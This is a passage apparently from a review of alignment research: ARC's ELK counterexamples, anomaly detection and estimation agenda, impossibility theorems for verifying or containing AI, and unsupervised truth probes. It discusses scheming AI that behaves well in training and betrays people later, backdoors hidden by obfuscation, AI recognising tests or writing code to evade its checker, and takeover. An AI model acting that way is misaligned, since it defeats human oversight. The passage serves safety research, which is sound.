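Christiano and colleagues defended the worst-case standard partly because it let them examine many training methods on paper in the time it would take to test one experimentally. They could also study failures that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. They worried, too, that a method which worked on systems of about human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this approach to that of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. The assumption is usually false, but a code that is secure under it is also secure when nobody is eavesdropping.

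The same essay identifies a common mistake in worst-case reasoning, which is to treat ordinary training like a hostile AI system. A hostile system will look for any gap in its overseers' defences, so closing only some of the gaps may achieve very little. Ordinary training does not search for dangerous networks, so if a few of the networks it could produce are dangerous, the risk depends on how common they are.

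The ELK counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator but not how often it would, which is a serious limitation. A method that produced an honest reporter nine times in ten would be very valuable, even though it would fail the worst-case standard. The standard makes more sense once the reporter is in use, because the vault's search for plans will tend to find any that the reporter wrongly approves.

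The cases may also never arise, as ARC said when it announced the contest. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post encouraging newcomers to enter, called the vault a "contrived hypothetical situation". A contest participant, in a review posted under ARC's forum announcement of the report, found it strange to reject a proposal because of a single counterexample. The reviewer wanted to rank proposals by how much they would reduce the chance of misalignment, and asked what ARC would do if it expected artificial general intelligence within two years and still had no worst-case solution.

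Christiano and colleagues did not treat a counterexample as a reason to stop using a method in practice. They wrote in the report that if someone gave them a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would train many reporters, using several of the penalties they had just found counterexamples to, and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter warned of tampering. They thought this might well work in simple cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to carry out searches of their own. They also suggested, as a caricature, that a method that stops working at a billion parameters on a tidy predictor might keep working up to a trillion on a messy real one.

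The counterexamples also do not amount to an impossibility theorem. Each defeats a method or a family of methods, and a new method may avoid them all. A theorem would need an exact definition of what it means for a model to know something, which Christiano and colleagues did not expect to have until someone had solved the problem. They would have considered even one case that captured the basic difficulty to be major progress. After finding weaknesses in several of their own counterexamples, they were unsure whether there was "any fundamental difficulty at all" or just a series of technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

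### Who took up the problem

The contest participant described a small subculture that formed around ELK in Berkeley, California, where many AI safety researchers live. ELK was one of the main topics of conversation there in January and February 2022, and people held weekend retreats about it. Many junior researchers used it to find out whether theoretical work suited them. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with the problem, and quite possibly more than 500. One friend came to Berkeley to work on ELK, stayed, and later joined Anthropic to work on overseeing models' written reasoning.

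These recollections suggest that the report brought new people into alignment research more than it led established researchers to change methods. The prize money, other recruitment efforts at the time, and a shortage of concrete problems for newcomers all helped. The reviewer also thought that ELK might have reduced independent thinking, and recalled that many people could not tell how it fitted into a wider plan for alignment. Another reviewer valued the episode for showing people how quickly or slowly such research progresses, and noted that ELK was still an open problem.

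The counterexamples led ARC's researchers to largely give up on solving ELK with better training data and look for ways to distinguish reporters by their internal structure. The approach that excited them most in 2021 was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. A translator's answers should agree with one another because they reflect structure in the predictor, while a simulator's agree because it searches for a consistent story. Christiano and colleagues admitted that they could not yet say what a "reason" for consistency was. ARC later published a paper on formalising a kind of informal mathematical reasoning, a problem it described as central to its approach to ELK.

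## The Alignment Research Center's turn to explaining neural networks, 2022 to 2026

After its 2022 contest, ARC had a counterexample to each main family of proposals for training an honest reporter. Its researchers then concentrated on the approach in the ELK report that had excited them most, finding the reasons for a network's outputs. The work has changed form several times since, and much of it now concerns estimating what a network will do without running it on sample inputs.

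### Unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from 2022, returns to the diamond in the vault. Trainers collect many cases in which the diamond stayed in place and look for a mechanistic explanation, derived from the predictor's weights and structure, of why its videos show a diamond in those cases. For example, the predictor might track atoms, and the picture might stay the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of them. When a new plan also produces a video of a safe diamond, the trainers check whether that explanation still holds. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the explanation fails even though the picture does not change.

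A real explanation would combine many mechanisms, and nobody could be sure which were harmless. Suppose the trainers believe that tampering accounts for at most 1 percent of their cases. The explanation contains three mechanisms: nobody tried to steal the diamond (70 percent of cases), the lock held (29.5 percent), and one nobody can interpret (0.5 percent). The third is rare enough to be tampering, so the system flags any new plan whose video depends on it.

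The same caution produces false alarms. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, a new defence is as unusual as a fake diamond, and the system may flag both. ARC suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. Any real defence affects the camera and the plate through the same cause, the diamond staying in place, whereas a thief who takes the diamond has to fool both sensors some other way. ARC thought an explanation might reveal this difference, but mostly set the idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation was.

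### Arguments short of proof

Proofs about large networks are usually out of reach, so ARC wanted a weaker standard. In 2022 Christiano and two colleagues proposed the presumption of independence, which treats two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. For example, a circuit might output 1 only when *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1 and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both being 1, so presuming independence gives 1/16. The correct figure is 1/8, because the pairs share *x*₂. ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. It can start from an estimate of 1/16 and be corrected when someone notices the overlap.

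The explanations would still have to be found, and the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes this step as the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. Explanations may be as large and unreadable as the network, so a computer would have to search for them during training. ARC hoped at first that an explanation would never need more numbers than the network it explains. The Game of Life is a counterexample, because its rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down but a regularity in it may depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC fell back on the weaker hope that a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it appears often when the game runs, so that a search that uses as much computation as running the game should find it.

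The search also makes sense only if explanations exist. ARC thinks they do because of the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, under which an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give two inputs the same output. Suppose a circuit takes 30 bits and returns 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none does is roughly e^(−1024). ARC conjectures that there is a fast checking program that would accept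 some fairly short text as evidence that this property is plausible for every circuit that has it, but would accept no text for 99 percent of random circuits.

ARC wrote that it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and pivot to a new research direction, if the conjecture is false. It is unusual for a research group to say so clearly in advance which negative result would change its agenda. ARC added that it might have worded the conjecture badly, in which case a refutation would matter less.

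### Rare failures

Explanations might also let researchers estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, without deciding which reasons are normal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan in which a slow, careful detector classifies outputs as catastrophic or not. Developers search for inputs that make catastrophe more likely and train the model to make it less likely.

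Random testing is a poor way to measure such small probabilities. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, alarms occur about once in 10^18 inputs, too rarely to observe by random testing. But if someone knew from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions were independent, they could estimate the probability of each one separately, with about three million inputs in all, and multiply the estimates.

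ARC first studied this problem in language models. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, methods that used the models' internals beat naive sampling. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks with random weights.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC said in 2025 that it had lacked a benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough, and it chose random sampling. Roughly, its matching sampling principle is that for any network, a mechanistic method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling can in the same time.

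The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from mid-2026, illustrates the rule with the question of what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Ten has two, and 12 has three because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. Someone who checks a thousand numbers at random and assumes the rest are similar will typically be wrong by about 1.6 percentage points.

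A mechanistic estimator starts from an argument that even and odd counts are equally common and that the counts for different numbers are independent. Its estimate is one half, adjusted only for the numbers it has checked. The typical error is about 0.0015 percentage points if the counts behave like coin tosses. Otherwise, the estimate may be badly wrong until somebody supplies a better argument.

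Under the principle, the estimator gets a network's weights, an explanation roughly no longer than the weights, and enough time to run 1/ε² inputs through the network. Its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is the error achieved by averaging the network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs. Because an explanation could simply state the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

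ARC asks only that an estimator match random sampling, because some facts can be explained only by counting cases. Suppose a program reads 100 bits but its output depends only on the first ten, and by chance it outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 combinations of those ten bits. An explanation can show that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, but the estimator must still check the combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, and its estimate will typically be off by 1.1 percentage points. Sampling 512 inputs at random gives a typical error of 2.2 points. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

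So far the gains are on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, each unit's average value, how much it varies, and how the units vary together. For example, if a unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit replaces negative values with zero, they can calculate without running the unit that its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

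They proved that for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth with *n* units per layer, sampling needs about *n* times as much computation as their method to reach the same high accuracy. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but they tested the method on the more common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. With 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 in networks with four. In networks with eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

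The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with an error below 30 percent. That many samples would have had only about a 1 percent chance of including such an event. These results are encouraging for ARC's purpose, but they depend on the weights being random. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate another, it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees do not cover partly trained networks. ARC has launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

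### Scrambled programs

It may be impossible to find the structure of a trained network from its finished weights alone. Most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble a program so that it behaves as before but no efficient algorithm can tell which of several equivalent programs of the same size it came from. A neural network is also a program. If someone scrambled its weights this way, reading them would reveal essentially nothing useful beyond what running the network reveals, and a rule for misbehaving when given a secret password could stay hidden.

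ARC proposes watching the network during training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, just as someone who watched a program being written would not need to unscramble it later. One version of the matching sampling principle therefore pairs every training algorithm with an explaining algorithm that runs alongside it and takes about as long. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

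The obstacle applies to an observer who sees only the finished program. ARC dropped that condition, much as computer scientists made consensus possible by dropping the assumption of unlimited delays. It is not known whether this is enough. According to the mid-2026 account, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into better estimates, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". However, ordinary training is not designed to scramble networks, so a method that fails on deliberately scrambled networks might still work on real ones.

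### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of the agenda. He thought the ambitious version had almost no chance of succeeding, though it might produce useful techniques.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that a network picks up from its data. A language model that reads "Barack" predicts "Obama", but nothing inside the network explains why a man of that name became president, so an explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it will miss a model that is only pretending to be well behaved. Matolcsi could not see how to decide which facts an explanation may assume. A search for deeper explanations might also waste effort deriving the law of gravity to connect falling apples with the Moon's orbit, even if the network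 had never connected them.

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) raises further problems for the 2022 plan. If a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defends it with its own swarm, it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed in place for the usual reason. Matolcsi expected even an unfamiliar drill to cause false alarms, while his colleagues thought it would take something stranger. He also doubted that a scheming AI's betrayal would look unusual, because such an AI behaves well in training and betrays people later for the same reason, which is to gain power.

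ARC also proposed separating tampering from honest defence by deleting some of the AI's planned actions and predicting what the cameras would show. Carrying out only part of an honest defence may lose the diamond, but the cameras will still agree, whereas carrying out only part of a tampering scheme may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty room. Matolcsi pointed out that if the robber is also tampering with the cameras, part of an honest defence will protect only some of them, so they will disagree and the AI will appear to be tampering. ARC acknowledged the weakness and had no solution.

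One ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that a formal theory of explanations would be valuable even if these particular uses failed. After further discussion, the researcher conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of facts learned from data.

By 2026 ARC had a bolder reply. It expects to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the input data as given. For instance, the rules of chess and how the two competing programs work should explain why losing a queen lowers a program's chance of winning. ARC prefers simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a network, while "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a search for simple facts should not produce the second.

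This gives Matolcsi a principled answer about where to draw the line, but it commits ARC to explaining far more than before. ARC accepts that this makes the agenda look more ambitious, and sees the clearer risk of being proved wrong as an advantage. ARC has moved closer to his view on anomaly detection. The mid-2026 account lists the method as optional and says it is "mostly on the back burner", because nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

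### Christiano's return

Christiano, who had left to work on AI safety for the US government, was back as ARC's executive director by August 2026. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) bases the agenda on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the surprising patterns they discovered by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent, which discovers far more complex behaviour, can also discover the explanations.

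He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also thinks that if the work is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet fully explain even the AlgZoo models, which are tiny networks trained on tasks such as picking out the second-largest number in a list.

Christiano still thinks the gamble is worthwhile because he sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

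Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He still headed ARC in November, when he told Patel he thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). As of 12 November, ARC's blog had no newer account of the agenda, and the period in which Christiano expected failure to become visible runs well into 2027.

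### Whether ARC abandoned ELK

An outsider could easily conclude that ARC had moved away from eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models, and says that ARC has since shifted its agenda. ARC's work on estimating the average output of a random network also has no obvious connection with the stolen diamond used to illustrate ELK.

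ARC's statements suggest that it postponed the ELK problem. In 2025 it still planned to use anomaly detection to catch outputs that fool the catastrophe detector, which is the same problem. In 2026 Christiano described an order of work that starts with explaining pure computations, moves on to events people can observe and define, and ends with hidden facts such as the presence of a diamond.

The counterexamples clearly contributed to the first change in ARC's work on ELK, the turn to explanations. They do not account for the later move to random networks, which ARC said it made because it needed a concrete measure of progress.

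Success with the current work would solve part of the original problem. Christiano expects that a good estimator could estimate the chance that "something would look horribly wrong if I investigated this", and that this chance would rise sharply when a model began trying to take over. But a model might take over in a way that no investigation would reveal. To handle that case, ARC would have to define the diamond as whatever normally causes the cameras to show one. Christiano has some thoughts on why this should work, but says they are "far from a complete story".

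## Proofs that alignment cannot be guaranteed in general, 2016 to 2026

ARC is betting that everything a network computes has an explanation somebody can find. Other writers argue from the theory of computation that no method can ever guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Roman Yampolskiy wrote an early paper of this kind in 2016, and several more appeared in 2025 and 2026. Most of the theorems they use are old and well established. The doubtful part is usually the step from a theorem about all programs to a conclusion about the systems people build.

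### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published an extension of Turing's proof about halting programs. Under Rice's theorem, if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Behavioural properties concern what a program does, rather than features of its text such as its length.

No algorithm can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe, because such an algorithm could also determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible. A program that runs forever and does nothing visible presumably counts as safe. Let B be any unsafe program. To find out whether a program M halts, write a new program that first runs M without visible effects and then behaves like B. The new program is safe if M never halts, because it never does anything visible, and unsafe if M halts, because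 it then behaves like B. Checking whether the new program is safe would therefore determine whether M halts. If the silent program counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe program in place of B.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this argument to confining a superintelligent machine until people had established that it was harmless. Their version of the new program runs an arbitrary calculation and then a routine that harms people. It does harm exactly when the calculation halts, so no procedure can decide for every program and input whether harm will follow. Assuming that a superintelligence could run any program and take in data as complex as the state of the world, they concluded that nobody can compute a strategy for containing it.

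This reasoning does apply to some individual machines. A laptop can run any program, so no procedure can predict for every file whether opening it will do damage. But the operating system can still block a program when it tries to delete something. Blocking works for harms that somebody has specified in advance, and it is easier to specify file deletion than every harm a superintelligence might cause.

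Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that approximate methods might bring the error rate arbitrarily close to zero, though never to zero. They point out that people use smartphones every day without proof that the next app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but computability theory cannot settle whether it would be. A monitor that missed one harmful act in a billion would not "contain" a machine in their sense, yet it would be far better than anything alignment researchers have now.

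The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* reaches a similarly limited conclusion about these results as a whole. It sorts dozens of them into five groups by mechanism: deduction (including Rice's and Löb's theorems), induction, causes that data cannot tell apart, tradeoffs (including Arrow's theorem), and problems that take too long to solve. The survey lists the containment result as proved, but describes the broader claim that AI is uncontrollable as less rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions". It concludes that the deductive results rule out 100 percent guarantees.

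### Rulebooks that need evidence

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes more precisely what fails. In its model, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one before it runs, using one finite rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Each rulebook may cover a program only if there is evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper treats three requirements separately: a program must never perform a forbidden operation, called opening the safe; it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds; and it must eventually answer every request.

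The gatekeeper can confirm every violation of the first requirement by running the program until the safe opens, but it cannot confirm every case of compliance. One program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and Pérez-Acle describes that conjecture as an open problem. For the other two requirements, neither rulebook can be complete. Nobody can watch a program answer infinitely many requests, for example, or wait long enough to be sure that a slow answer will never come.

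Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a category of behaviour only if a finite record is enough to establish each case. A finite record can show that a program published a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never open the safe. Any rulebook that certifies only safe programs also fails to certify some safe program not much longer than the rulebook itself. That program searches for evidence that the rulebook certifies it, and opens the safe if it finds any. Certifying the program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook never does, and the program searches forever without opening the safe.

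A time limit makes the question decidable, because a checker can run the program for the permitted number of steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than that on every program. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict the checker gives on that program well before the limit is wrong.

These are worst cases, and Pérez-Acle measured how often ordinary programs are unsafe. Among 2.2 million random programs, excluding those whose status could not be established, about 1.6 percent were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. Pérez-Acle describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring about accidents, but less so about a capable AI that writes code to get past its checker.

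### Systems that rewrite themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no verifier of a truly general AI can be sound (never certifying an unsafe system), complete (certifying every safe system) and fast at once. The argument relies on Rice's theorem for unlimited inputs and, for finite computers, on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure.

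The proof treats a program's run as a finite grid that records the contents of memory at each step. For each program, one can write a statement that is true of some finite grid exactly when the program halts. If a method could prove that a statement is true of no finite grid whenever that is the case, it would identify every program that runs forever, which is impossible. So no method can establish safety across all possible finite computers, although Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can check any single finite system in principle.

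Gumbau Mezquita argues that the wider guarantee is needed because an AI might rewrite itself into a different system. The paper's second main theorem is that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if people know a system is safe now, they cannot decide whether it will be safe after its next change. If so, only systems that have stopped changing what they do could be given a lasting safety certificate.

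The paper's own example shows that this conclusion does not follow from the theorem. There, a program is "safe" if it answers every request, and the rewrite leaves it able to answer only one. No general method can determine whether the rewrite changes a program's safety, because none can determine whether the program answered every request to begin with. But anyone who knows that a program answers every request also knows that its rewritten version does not.

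Other rules of self-modification do make the future of a safe program undecidable. For instance, each new version might have to finish an arbitrary calculation chosen by the old one before it answers anything. Designers could instead let a system make only changes that come with a proof of safety. The system would then reject some harmless improvements, and it would meet the Löbian obstacle if it had to approve successors whose actions it could not check one by one. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but they still let a system keep changing.

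### Barriers of cost

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, relies mainly on cost and scarcity instead of undecidability. Yao claims five barriers:

- Safe policies make up a set of zero volume among all possible policies.
- Verifying that a policy is safe is coNP-complete.
- Developers cannot collect enough examples of rare disasters to train on.
- The rules of safety contain more information than a feasible network can store.
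- Training for capability generally pushes against safety.

The second is the closest to standard computer science. One harmful input shows that a policy is unsafe and is quick to check. Showing that none exists may require checking every input, and no known method is fast in every case. Yao assumes that the system is flexible enough to fit any pattern on a large set of inputs, and that "safe" means no catastrophe on any possible input.

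Yao justifies this standard by arguing that society tolerates less risk as the possible damage grows. Under a simple version of this rule, people who accept an accident that kills 10 once a century would accept one that kills 10,000 only once in 100,000 years. The tolerable error approaches zero as capability increases without limit, but it is above zero for any system anyone could build. Yao replies that the barriers also hold for small nonzero tolerances. Whether they do depends on what the tolerance measures. If it is the share of inputs that cause harm, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 percent confidence that the share is below one in a billion. Such a test is expensive but possible, though it would be little evidence of safety if real use differs from the tests or the system can recognise when it is being tested.

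The zero-volume claim is an even weaker reason for despair. It would matter if developers picked policies at random, but they don't. Networks in which one particular weight is exactly zero also have zero volume among all networks, and an engineer can make one by setting that weight to zero.

### Building systems that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem and conclude that designers do not need to judge every possible AI if they can build one that they know how to judge. Similarly, many individual Diophantine equations are easy to settle even though no algorithm decides all of them. The paper proposes starting with components that have been proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof.

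An ordinary feed-forward network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If its input has *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2^*L* inputs. It takes less computation to run a second program, the judge, on each output and replace anything it rejects with a harmless stock reply. The combined system's outputs then always pass the judge's check. The difficulty returns with agents, which call a model repeatedly and may never stop, so Melo and colleagues want every system to have a counter or similar mechanism that forces it into a final state.

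Knowing that a program always halts is not enough to settle whether it is safe. Suppose a program takes a number *n*, tests Goldbach's conjecture on the even numbers from 4 to *n*, and opens the safe if it finds an exception. It always halts, but it keeps the safe closed for every *n* only if the conjecture is true. The size of the input must also be limited, as in the feed-forward network example.

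Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected this approach, writing that restricted classes of programs "cannot be useful" for containing a superintelligence. They argued that a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change needs a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input. They did not prove this claim, and it seems too strong. Every real computer has limited memory, and a limit of, say, 10^30 steps would not interfere with any practical task.

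A much stronger objection is that checking a system can take too much computation. There are roughly 10^301 possible prompts of 1,000 bits, which is about 125 characters of plain text. Gumbau Mezquita argues, in reply to Melo and colleagues, that even one fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard to check. Developers may still hope to choose a system that is easier to check than the worst case, but they train networks to perform well, and nobody has shown that the most capable ones are also easy to check. The judge removes the need to check the network, but somebody must then write a program that recognises harm in any output, including harm that people would miss. This is close to the problem of the stolen diamond, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

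Engineers already use restricted systems for narrower purposes. Pérez-Acle lists a verifier for extensions to an operating system's kernel, which accepts only programs it can prove safe, and proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof. Both reject some safe programs, and how many they reject depends on the rule. In tiny models with three states, a rule that rejected any program whose text contained the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 percent of the safe programs. With five states, it accepted only 47.3 percent.

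Guarantees for language models have more gaps. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) offers machine-checked guarantees for parts of such systems. One concerns how much edits to a text change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. This guarantee requires a condition that held for 98 to 100 percent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 percent of short adversarial queries.

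### Who wants alignment work to stop

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Yao and Alfonseca and colleagues in arguing that society should not wait for a solution that may never come. Großmann wants resources to go into making institutions more resilient to harm from AI. Part of the argument is that a system that fails once in a million uses will still fail a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day. But Großmann accepts that worst-case theorems do not rule out success with restricted systems, and sees alignment research as a useful way to control risk.

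The philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further, calling alignment "a fool's errand" in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. Arvan's argument is about evidence, not computation. A model that always tells the truth and one that will tell the truth only until it gains power behave identically in every test so far. Arvan therefore proposes relying on policing, military force and social incentives, as people do with one another. Yet the same argument applies to people, since someone who has worked honestly for twenty years may still be planning to steal. The argument shows that testing cannot provide certainty, but it does not show that alignment research is futile.

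MIRI made the best-known call to halt AI development. In a statement that Großmann quotes, it wants development to stop until researchers have solved alignment, which presupposes that they can. Some writers on alignment forums, however, want to stop because they consider lasting control impossible in principle. They mainly argue that self-sustaining machines would evolve towards conditions in which people cannot live. Other forum members have replied that this is a plausible danger but not a logical necessity.

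Several authors accept the theorems but want alignment work to continue in another form. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses Gödel's and Turing's results to argue that sufficiently powerful models will be unpredictable, and proposes its own approach to alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends treating each safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, a standard that no theorem about universal checkers rules out.

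### Whether anyone changed course

No research group appears to have changed course because of these proofs. Melo and colleagues come closest, since they use undecidability to argue for building safety into a system's design and plan to apply the idea to language models. But they say their article restates established theorems, and they present it as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's existing proposal to build provably safe systems. Computer scientists were also developing ways to verify restricted classes of programs by the 1980s, long before anyone applied Rice's theorem to superintelligence.

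These proofs did not affect alignment research, probably because hardly anyone in the field was trying to build a checker for all possible programs. ARC did change its plans because of a narrower obstacle, the difficulty of reading scrambled programs, which threatened work it was trying to do.

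## Experimental failures as a comparison, 2022 to 2026

Experiments on particular models have sometimes changed researchers' plans within a year or two, while theorems about all possible programs changed hardly anyone's. Two well-documented cases involve methods for interpreting a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing an answer. Researchers hoped that one method would find which statements a model represents as true, and that the other would split its activations into concepts people can recognise.

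### Looking for truth without labels

A model may write something false even though its activations contain the right answer, perhaps because it is imitating a common mistake. This is a simple version of the ELK problem. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads answers from activations, but they normally need correctly labelled examples, and people can't label questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a probe that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS).

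For each yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they gave the model one text that ended in "Yes" and another that ended in "No". They subtracted the average activation for each ending, so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, *p*⁺ for "Yes" and *p*⁻ for "No". Training minimises the average over all questions of

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

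The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to fit this pattern.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS stayed above 82 percent. The loss does not determine which of the probe's two classes means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate to calculate CCS's score.

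### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. For example, a probe can give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when a question contains the letter k, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question, so no probe can have a lower loss, yet this one detects only the letter k. The same is true for any other property of a question. They also proved, for a slightly corrected loss, that one can alter any probe to follow any such property without changing its loss.

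The proof is short, like Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that any reward function can explain any behaviour, and it has a similar limit. A real probe is a simple function of the activations, so it may be unable to detect the letter k, and even if it can, training might find truth first. Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, therefore tested what training finds.

The researchers asked a model with 70 billion parameters whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing. In many training runs, CCS instead learned to distinguish perfectly between prompts ending in "Banana" and those ending in "Shed". In a more realistic test, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from an expert called Alice, and CCS learned her opinion instead of the reviewer's.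 The researchers acknowledged that the probe may only have detected whether the words "positive" and "negative" matched. In a third test, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the probes repeated her wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics.

CCS also mostly agreed with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most and ignores logical consistency, so the special loss seems to have contributed little. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble, because a model that predicts human writing needs to represent what many different people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Their theorems and experiments could not establish this conjecture.

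Some researchers tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) normalises activations within clusters to reduce the influence of other prominent features, since the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. The refutation narrowed this line of work because negation consistency alone could no longer serve as a test for knowledge. Researchers still pursued the wider aim of finding a model's unstated beliefs without labels, using other methods.

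### How a sparse autoencoder works

Activations are hard to read partly because a single neuron can respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts than neurons and represents each concept as a direction in its activations, spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

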